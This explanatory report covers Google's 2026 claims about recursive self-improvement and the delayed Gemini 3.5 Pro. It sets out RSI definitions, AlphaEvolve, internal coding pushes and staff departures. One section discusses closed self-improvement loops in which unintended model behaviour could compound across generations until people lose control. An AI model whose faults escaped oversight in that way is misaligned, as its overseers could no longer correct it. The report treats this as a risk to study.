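# Google's September 2026 claim of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and the missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

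## What recursive self-improvement means, and how Google names its models

On 2 September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of its small, fast AI models, and said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped to refine the models behind it. The next day, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported in Fortune that Google had begun to present the pace of these releases as a sign that it was at the forefront of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Google had still not released its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which chief executive Sundar Pichai had said would arrive in June. Whether this delay conflicts with Google's claim depends on how RSI is defined and on how much one can infer from a Flash model about a laboratory's best work.

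### From Good's argument to the usage of 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Some quotations omit this condition, but the fuller passage on the e-book service Bookmate includes it.

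Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, including AI research. The passage doesn't cover how much a weaker machine could contribute. AI laboratories in 2026 are still at that earlier stage, and the term "recursive self-improvement" has broadened to include it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) strictly. Its *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to something milder that Anthropic said it was already seeing, AI that helps speed up AI research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI more loosely still, as "when AI systems help train their successors". Axios' *Models that improve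 on their own are AI's next big thing* equates it with models that keep learning after training ends, which is a different technique.

Google's own researchers tend to use a loose definition of RSI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a process in which AI helps its own research and development, which yields better AI, which helps the research further. The report describes weak loops of this kind, with people still involved, as "arguably already at play". On that definition, Google would have reached RSI well before its September claim of progress towards it, as would every laboratory whose staff write research code with AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, used the term in much the same way in November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*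 (2026), he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next ones.

Loose uses of "recursive" tend to ignore the difference between repeated optimization and recursive improvement, which Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field. A program that tunes a model overnight has optimized it, but the process is recursive only if the tuned model is then better at the next round of tuning. Wen finds that existing studies show this in limited settings but have not established improvement that reliably accelerates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point, that evidence of AI assisting research does not show that the gains reinforce one another, still less that the research could sustain itself.

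### Three degrees

Most of the disagreement is about how much work people still do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts the methods by who validates each improvement. Its three classes closely match three degrees of RSI: assisted development, the supervised loop and the closed loop.

In assisted development, people do the research and AI is a tool. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AI-assisted research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in a post that Fortune (2025) reported. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), rejects the label because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at judging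 its own results. By this standard, "close to RSI" means almost nothing, since all the leading developers already use AI this way.

In a supervised loop, agents run a series of experiments within limits that people set and check. Anthropic gives every model it releases the same small test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, then repeatedly rewrites, runs and times it to make it as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as the speed-up of a real training run. Outsiders could test a laboratory's claim to be close to RSI in this sense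 if they knew what people had fixed beforehand, how much each round gained, and whether the gains remained in the finished model.

No laboratory has publicly shown a closed loop, in which each generation of models produces the next without people. A hypothetical example is each new Claude being "built by the version before it", a phrase from an Anthropic post that Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In this sense, "close to RSI" is a forecast that human researchers will soon no longer be needed, and it requires far stronger evidence than a fast release schedule.

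Public discussion easily shifts between these meanings. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), summarizing an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that self-improvement "may already be underway", that humans are still in the loop, and that, according to one researcher, true self-improving systems are "right around the corner". These claims can all be true only if the term means different things in different claims.

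AI's autonomy can also vary between tasks within a single laboratory. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates the autonomy of AI in the model's own development tasks on a five-level scale. The ratings ranged from level 2, where AI executes procedures that people specify, to level 4, where it plans and iterates towards a goal that people have set. Contributors saw much more room for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research organization, including its people, and observes that a highly autonomous workflow may contribute little to improvement if its outputs fail evaluation or never reach the next model. A laboratory with many people in the loop could therefore have stronger feedback than a more autonomous one.

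### Why the closed loop worries safety researchers

Speed is one reason. If a capability x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If better AI also speeds up the rate of progress, that percentage rises. If dx/dt = kx², for example, then x = 1/(C − kt), which becomes infinite at the finite time t = C/k. Genewein and colleagues discuss this "hyperbolic" growth as a theoretical possibility and list reasons a real system would fall short of it. Experiments take time and computing power, better chips need factories, and models trained repeatedly on their own output often stop improving or get worse.

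According to Fortune (2026), though, many safety experts fear that even a brief acceleration could cause trouble if alignment (the work of making models follow human intentions and values) fails to keep up. Anthropic says that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and that if such models built their successors, these faults could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lost control. In a supervised loop, someone is there who can notice the faults. Chen and colleagues think the stakes are highest in closed loops that also rewrite their own standard of what counts as "better", because the process is then not tied to anything outside the system.

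Many AI researchers share these worries. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample probably leans towards people with strong views, since the team invited 182 people and chose some of them because they had published on the subject. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

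OpenAI is pursuing an automated researcher partly in the hope that it could also work on alignment. But the company concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026), published four days after the Gemini release, that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely.

### How developers build a model, and where agents come in

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and building one means finding good values for them. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, roughly a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, a training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The pretrained weights encode a lot of information, but the model does not reliably follow instructions.

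Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a scorer grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good grades. This stage is part of "post-training", and heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that improvements increasingly come from this phase. Developers also evaluate the model throughout, using benchmarks and safety tests, and use the results to decide whether to continue, release it or discard it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns that real pipelines are messier than this sequence.

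An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, sees the result and acts again until it meets a stopping condition. Agents can take over work at each stage of building a model. For pretraining, they can write code, prepare or generate data and watch the run for faults, though the run still takes as long as the chips need. In reinforcement learning, they can write practice tasks and scorers and try out settings. In evaluation, they can run the tests, sort the failures and suggest what to change. Together, these steps form a loop that refines a model. An agent proposes a change to the data or the settings, trains a trial version, tests it, keeps or drops the change, and starts again.

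The quality of the scorer limits how well such a loop can work. Chen and colleagues report that models improve by training on their own output when a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but that the method works less well elsewhere. Such loops should therefore help coding first.

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases of research (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

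### Flash, Pro and the flagship

Each round of a refining loop uses computing power, and retraining a small model uses less than retraining a large one. Shao cites people interviewed by the Wall Street Journal who said that this lets several Google teams test different changes to Flash in parallel, while changes to Pro tie up more resources.

The number in a Gemini model's name gives its version, and the word gives its size. Flash models are small and fast, for users who want quick answers at low cost. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, calls the model a "workhorse" and compares it with "larger frontier models", meaning the most capable of the day. Pro models are larger and were Google's flagships. Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore has a higher version number than Gemini 3.5 Pro but belongs to a lower class, so Flash releases do not replace the missing Pro. The scheme lasted until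 October, when Google began naming its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists them as Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

Observers usually judge a laboratory by its largest model because increasing size and training compute has been the most dependable way to improve capability. The largest model therefore indicates how far a laboratory can go when it isn't trying to keep costs low. Developers also often "distil" the large model by training a cheaper one to imitate its outputs. In early September Google had no current flagship. Its best entry on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking that combines several benchmarks into one score, was Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place.

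A company can have more capable models than the ones it has released. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and one described companies that would hold back a large model and sell only distilled versions of it. The absence of Gemini 3.5 Pro is therefore weak evidence about which models Google uses internally.

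Methods that work on small models do not always work on large ones, so success with Flash is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a larger model. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

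## How Google came to speak of self-improvement, May 2025 to August 2026

By September 2026 Google had been saying for more than a year that its AI models helped build later ones. In May 2025 it made a modest claim, accompanied by a measurement, that an agent had found faster code for one step in the training of Gemini. By the summer of 2026 Google's researchers were predicting that agents would generate significant parts of Gemini, and a Google DeepMind executive was calling recursive self-improvement a reason for the industry's spending on data centres.

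### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), published on 14 May, introduced an agent that improves computer programs by trial and selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to supply instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores each attempt. If the aim is to make code faster, the evaluator might time each version and reject any that gives wrong answers.

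AlphaEvolve then repeats a few steps many times. It puts some of the better programs it has found so far in a prompt and has Gemini models propose changes. Gemini Flash quickly supplies a wide range of ideas, and Gemini Pro supplies deeper suggestions. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and AlphaEvolve stores the good ones in a database, which supplies programs for later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the language model providing the mutations and the evaluator's scores determining which programs survive. AlphaEvolve also tries to keep its programs varied, for example in length or complexity, because a search that kept only the top scorer could get stuck on an approach with no room left to improve.

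This loop changes programs rather than Gemini's weights, and it bears on RSI because Google uses some of those programs to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This sped up one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that carry out a basic operation on a chip) by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% gain in speed shortens a task by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23), so these figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

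Google DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and that the agent had removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip. It said kernel optimization that used to take experts weeks now took days of automated experiments. The time saved may matter more for AI research than the 1%, because it frees scarce engineers to try other ideas.

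AlphaEvolve is a supervised loop whose benefits reach the models it runs on. The improvement would be recursive in Wen's sense only if a better Gemini also helped AlphaEvolve find more in the next round. Google DeepMind said it expected AlphaEvolve to get better as language models did, but gave no figures comparing one round with the next.

The week after the announcement, at Google's I/O developer conference, the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis replied, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He called AlphaEvolve "an interesting first experiment" and agreed that a self-improvement loop could speed up progress, citing AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go in less than a day. But chess and Go are limited,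 well-defined games, and Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether the approach could work more generally.

A year later Google DeepMind was more confident. Its *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update of 7 May 2026, describes the agent as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days the agent had found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of data that a computer can reach quickly), a job that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, wrote of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update ends with a prediction that the next breakthroughs will come from "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves". That prediction goes beyond the results listed, in which AlphaEvolve optimizes other programs. The results include no new figure for Gemini's training. Neither announcement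 uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

AlphaEvolve also takes more human work to use than its list of results suggests. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had set up most of its experiments on open mathematical problems in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. Google opened the agent to all its cloud customers in July 2026, but they still have to provide a starting algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

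### The coding strike team and Brin's memo

AlphaEvolve works on problems that a program can score. Most of a researcher's job is harder to score, and in April 2026 The Information reported that Google was trying to automate more of it. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which summarizes the report, Google DeepMind had formed a team of researchers and engineers to improve Gemini's coding. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run pretraining for Gemini, led the team. It concentrated on long tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, in which a model has to read files and work out what the user wants. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved.

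Brin wrote in an internal memo that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers" of code. He required every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Google also ranked teams by how much they used its internal coding tool, Jetski.

On its own, "primary developers" describes assisted development, since a model can write most of a company's code while people still choose every project and review every result. Brin's reasons went further. He told employees that a strong coding agent, combined with AI that could handle mathematics and run experiments, might eventually automate much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026), another summary of the report, adds that he saw better coding as a step towards AI that improves itself and drives research autonomously.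 That would be a closed loop, but Brin set it as a goal and did not say that Google had one.

Google was also behind in AI coding, the skill that Brin thought would lead to self-improvement. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, had put AI's share of the company's code at about 50%, as heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reports, while Anthropic claimed to write almost all of its code with AI. The comparison is rough because companies count such code differently, and Anthropic's own figure for merged code in May was lower, at more than 80%. Still, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described anxiety among Google's leaders about falling behind. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported for Reuters that at an April town hall with hundreds of employees,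 Brin had urged Google DeepMind to move faster.

One part of the plan would be hard for outsiders to check. Google was relying more on models trained on its own internal code, which differs a lot from the public code normally used to train coding agents. It can't release these models, but it hoped they would speed up its engineers and help build better public models, which are all that outsiders would see. A Google spokesperson told The Information that employees had widely adopted the internal coding tools and that these were greatly speeding up the development of Google's models. The statement, as Wallstreetcn relays it, contains no measurement.

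The Information later reported that Google, still trying to catch up with Anthropic, was reorganizing the strike team. The team would change how Google trained its models to make them better at coding and other office work, such as creating presentations. Google also gave the team, which had begun as a short-term group, a formal structure.

### What the Gemini leaders predicted in May

Google's researchers soon also talked about self-improvement in public. On the day Gemini 3.5 Flash launched in May 2026, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind interviewed four leaders of the Gemini project, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, for Google's developer channel. He asked them what they expected by the following year's I/O conference.

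The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes the first substantial answer to Kavukcuoglu. He said "self-learning" might be happening in a year's time. He said the models already wrote code very well, and the team used them in its research and would gradually rely on them more. Eventually, the team would use them to improve "various components of Gemini itself", "at least at the experimental level". He expected Google to be on that path by the next year, and probably to be discussing results. Dean made a stronger prediction in the same transcript. He expected the models, along with agents working on self-improvement, to generate "significant components of our models" while Google's researchers guided the work.

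The exact words and speakers are a little uncertain, because the Transcript Desk edited the conversation for readability and its speaker labels are unreliable. For example, the transcript shows Vinyals joking that he thought the name Gemini came from his having twins, and Shazeer making the same joke a few minutes later. It is still clear enough that the group was forecasting a supervised loop and expected researchers to stay in charge.

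As an example of what would change, Kilpatrick said that a lead researcher who now asks a colleague to try an experiment and report back next week would ask a model instead. Dean had said earlier in the conversation that many Gemini researchers run small experiments, present the results, and combine the ideas that look promising. Agents could take over much of this work, since each experiment is small and produces a number that people can compare.

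The same people also described obstacles to such a loop. One was evaluation, which Vinyals called "incredibly hard", because test questions leak into training data and scores often fail to match what users value. Another was waiting time. Shazeer pointed out that agents depend on tools designed for people, and that 29 and a half days of a 30-day task might be spent waiting for those tools. A faster or cleverer model would do little to shorten that wait.

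They also had a more familiar explanation for Flash's rapid progress. Vinyals said that in each generation Google had managed to pack the Pro model's intelligence into Flash, and that the trend seemed to be accelerating. Google did this by distillation, now using one excellent "teacher" model where earlier work had used 50. Flash can therefore improve steeply by learning from a good larger model, released or not, without any agent having improved anything.

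Dean and Vinyals both left Google in August to found a company called Discovery Loop.

### A game and a robot

Google used the word "self-improvement" in its launch material that same day for something quite different. A caption in Google's *Gemini 3.5*, the post that also promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for the following month, describes a video game that two agents developed in "a rapid self-improvement loop". Google called one agent the builder and the other the player. Both ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity, Google's software for developers who work with agents. The names suggest that the builder changes the game and the player plays it to find out what needs to change next.

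The game improved, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did not change, and a better game does not help anyone build a better model. This kind of agent loop is useful for programmers, but it does not amount even to assisted development of AI. Elsewhere in the post, Google says that 3.5 Flash can reliably carry out workflows of many steps "under supervision".

The August demonstration came closer to self-improvement. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, of 13 August 2026, shows a robotics model in training, with Gemini 3.7 Flash working in "a 3 agent graph loop that helps the robot learn faster". A graph here is normally a fixed plan of which agent passes its work to which. Google credits Gemini's "multimodal understanding", its ability to interpret images and video as well as text, so the agents may have been watching the robot's attempts and judging them. Google DeepMind says on its product page that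 the arrangement was meant to "speed up the training loop", but doesn't say by how much.

Here Gemini was helping to train a robotics model, but Google did not suggest that the robotics model would go on to improve Gemini. Google also did not credit agents with making Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it called "a direct result of developer feedback and algorithmic innovations". Shao later used both demonstrations as a baseline for the September announcement, in which Google said for the first time in a Flash launch that loops had refined the Gemini models.

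### Sekhon's case for the spending

Less than two weeks before the robotics demonstration, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on AI, Amir Efrati reported for The Information. Sekhon, a former Yale statistics professor who had joined in April from the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, was speaking at Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2026*, held at the University of California, Berkeley, on 1 and 2 August. Efrati noted that researchers had used the term since at least early 2023 but that companies had begun using it publicly only in recent weeks.

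Sekhon said that current technology did not qualify as RSI, according to Efrati's article, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* (2026). He saw only "precursors", such as companies using models to help design parts of other models, and he did not find these shocking, since people had used steam engines to make the next steam engine. His standard is stricter than the one in Genewein and colleagues' report, also from Google DeepMind, which counts weak loops with people in them. It is closer to the one in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), in which Axios argued a few days later that the industry had not yet achieved full RSI because people still chose the research goals and validated the results.

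Sekhon nonetheless expected RSI "within the next couple of years" and thought it unwise to bet against it. On a panel later in the event, Vinyals and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said it might arrive by 2027 or 2028. Efrati, however, wrote that the industry was "nowhere near" a model that could independently redesign its own architecture and develop an entirely new model. In his account, none of the speakers offered a measurement of the industry's progress.

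The forecast matters to investors because AI revenues, in Sekhon's words, "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far". He warned of an "air pocket" in which companies spend the money and the revenue does not arrive. He called the spending the "biggest scientific bet civilization has ever made". Railways may have cost more, he said, but engineers already knew how to build them. Besides RSI, Sekhon cited competition between the United States and China as a reason for the spending, according to Roger's conference notes, *Agentic AI Summit 2026*.

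The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, roughly twice as much as a year earlier, and expected to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82%, but Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after such investments, was negative for the first time, by about $5.9 billion. A company in that position benefits if investors believe that RSI is near, which is a reason to discount Sekhon's timetable. His admission about revenue is easier to believe because it ran against that interest.

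## How Gemini 3.5 Pro went missing, May to September 2026

While Google's executives and researchers talked about self-improvement, the company was failing to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google said little about why, so most of what outsiders know comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. They largely agree that the model was weak at coding, but reports conflict on whether Google still meant to release it.

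### The June promise

Sundar Pichai introduced Gemini 3.5 Pro on stage at the I/O conference on 19 May 2026. He said Google was using the model internally and "it's showing great improvements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*. In that day's launch post for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google also said it was using 3.5 Pro internally and added that "we look forward to rolling it out next month".

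Google's latest Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already looking old. It dated from February, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, and Google said in the launch post that the new Flash model beat it on difficult tests of coding and agent work. From 19 May, Google's strongest coding model was therefore the small Flash model, and 3.5 Pro had to be better than Flash to be worth releasing.

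Pichai had also conceded in May that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task with tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* reports his explanation that Google lacked the kind of coding product that supplies its competitors with data. The owner of a widely used coding product can see which changes developers accept and where the model goes wrong, and can train the next model on that record. A company with few such users has to get its training examples elsewhere.

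June ended without the model and without a new date from Google.

### What employees told Bloomberg

On 16 July, Julia Love and Davey Alba reported for Bloomberg that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve it, particularly at coding. Ten current and former employees, who declined to be named, described frustration inside the company and a fear that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling ahead. One of them said that Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, and that the results were disappointing.

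Google was due to release the model in late June. 9to5Google infers that development went through a "reset" between the conference and the missed launch. The inference is plausible, since a developer with a finished model has little reason to change its training data, but it depends on a single anonymous account.

Counted from the end of June, the model was about two weeks late when Bloomberg published. "Months behind" makes more sense if the delay is counted from the May conference, where many people had expected Google to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Cai later put the delay at two months as of August, citing two people who said internal tests had shown the model still lagging behind rivals in areas such as coding.

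Bloomberg's sources blamed Google's organization as much as its technology. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the Android team were each building AI coding tools, according to Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026), and employees had to compete for computing power to use AI in their own work. Several layers of managers and product teams also had input before a release. Google has to fit Gemini into Search, Maps, YouTube and many other products, while an independent laboratory can launch a model in one chatbot.

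The fullest summary of Bloomberg's article is *谷歌大跌5%* ("Google Falls 5%"), written in Chinese by 杨 for the financial site Wallstreetcn. Former employees compared coordinating all these teams to boiling an ocean. They said that Brin and others had pushed for faster work on AI coding but that internal factions had got in the way. Some engineers believed on principle that people, not AI, should write code. Google had at first restricted its staff from using Gemini to write or analyse code, for fear that proprietary code would leak into training data. It later relaxed the rule, but by then it had lost many chances to experiment. The restriction would have worsened the data shortage Pichai described, because Google's own programmers are the large group of users it could most easily have learned from.

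Google replied that AI now generated 75% of its internal code, which engineers reviewed before use. Its finance chief had elsewhere put the share at about 50%. Even the higher figure measures only how much Google's staff use AI to write code, and Google's flagship model could still be worse at coding than its competitors.

Google was also trying to fix the organizational problem. Kavukcuoglu was working with the main engineering group to merge the internal coding tools, and Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* adds that the company was combining them under its Antigravity software.

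People who are frustrated with an employer, or have left it, may exaggerate how disorganized it is. But people who knew about Gemini's development gave Cai a similar account in August. Two of them said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding, and four said that bureaucracy slowed Google's releases. The two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

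### "Currently in testing"

Google did not dispute that the model was late. A spokesperson said on 16 July that the company was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners, and was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models", according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after Bloomberg's report.

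The spokesperson also said that Google was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". Google did not give these talks as a reason for the delay, and Bloomberg's sources pointed to coding. The remark might still suggest that officials were holding the model back, as they had recently held back others. OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in June Anthropic had temporarily disabled its most advanced models after an export control order.

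An unreleased version may have appeared in public for half an hour that month. *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), reports that a user called Harshith posted screenshots that appeared to show Gemini 3.5 Pro on Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different AI models. Harshith managed only one test before the model disappeared, which was to draw a picture by writing code in the SVG format. If the screenshots are genuine, Google had a version that outsiders could use, which fits its statement about testing. One drawing is almost no evidence of the model's quality.

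On 21 July, five days after the statement, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, presumably the upgraded Flash model the spokesperson had mentioned. According to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026), Google also launched a cheaper version, Flash-Lite, and a security model, Flash Cyber, but not 3.5 Pro, which it again described as in testing.

On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call the next day, Pichai told investors that "Gemini 3.5 Pro is currently in testing" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). He went straight on to Gemini 4, saying Google had begun its most ambitious pretraining run yet for that model. When analysts asked why Gemini 3.5 Pro had been delayed, he replied that "there are many attributes on which we are still at the frontier", as The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reports, and he acknowledged that coding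 needed to improve.

Pichai said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*. A base model is the product of pretraining, and its quality partly determines how much post-training can improve it. If 3.5 Pro's base was too small for the mid-2026 frontier, new coding data and more reinforcement learning could have improved the model without making it competitive. Pichai did not say this about 3.5 Pro, but The Decoder noticed that the model did not seem to be part of Google's plan to release new models every month.

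### The August departures and Kavukcuoglu's appointment

Google DeepMind had been losing senior people since the start of the summer. Nolan reports that within one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, left for Anthropic.

On 5 August Google announced a larger change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contained two messages to staff from Pichai and Demis Hassabis. Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai and responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Google did not appoint a new chief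 executive for the laboratory.

Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day. He left with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals had led Gemini with Dean, and Ghemawat had built much of Google's early infrastructure with Dean. Google invested in the company. A spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's exit were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

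Kavukcuoglu was the only one still at Google of the four Gemini leaders who had publicly discussed self-improvement in May. The three who were gone included Dean, who had predicted at the time that agents would generate significant components of Google's models.

Hassabis had not been managing Gemini closely, so the reorganization seems unlikely to have been a punishment for the late flagship. Cai's sources said that he had handed most of that work to deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis wrote to staff that Gemini was "in good hands" with Kavukcuoglu and the project's other leaders, and had been for some time. For this reason, Peers concluded in The Information's *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little. On these accounts, Google promoted the executive who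 was already responsible for Gemini while 3.5 Pro was running late.

The appointment may have mattered more for the supply of chips. Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind both want the company's TPUs, and one of Cai's sources said that cloud executives expected Kavukcuoglu to ease the tension over who gets them. Cai also reported that Brin had been using his influence as a co-founder to direct resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement (the closed loop), which the article defines as the point when the technology can improve without human intervention. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement.

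Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro in their messages of 5 August. Pichai wrote about demand for Flash and about unnamed "upcoming model releases", and Hassabis wrote about "new models including Gemini 4".

### Had Google shelved the model?

Two days later the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 instead. The article stated this as fact and did not attribute it to anyone. IT之家 relayed it as a report that Google may have shelved the model, which fits the evidence better.

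Kan and colleagues had told clients on 9 July that, according to "industry chatter", 3.5 Pro was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and worse than the open Chinese model GLM 5.2. If this was right, Google had a strong reason not to release it, because a flagship worse than a model anyone can download would have damaged Google's reputation and attracted few customers at a flagship's price.

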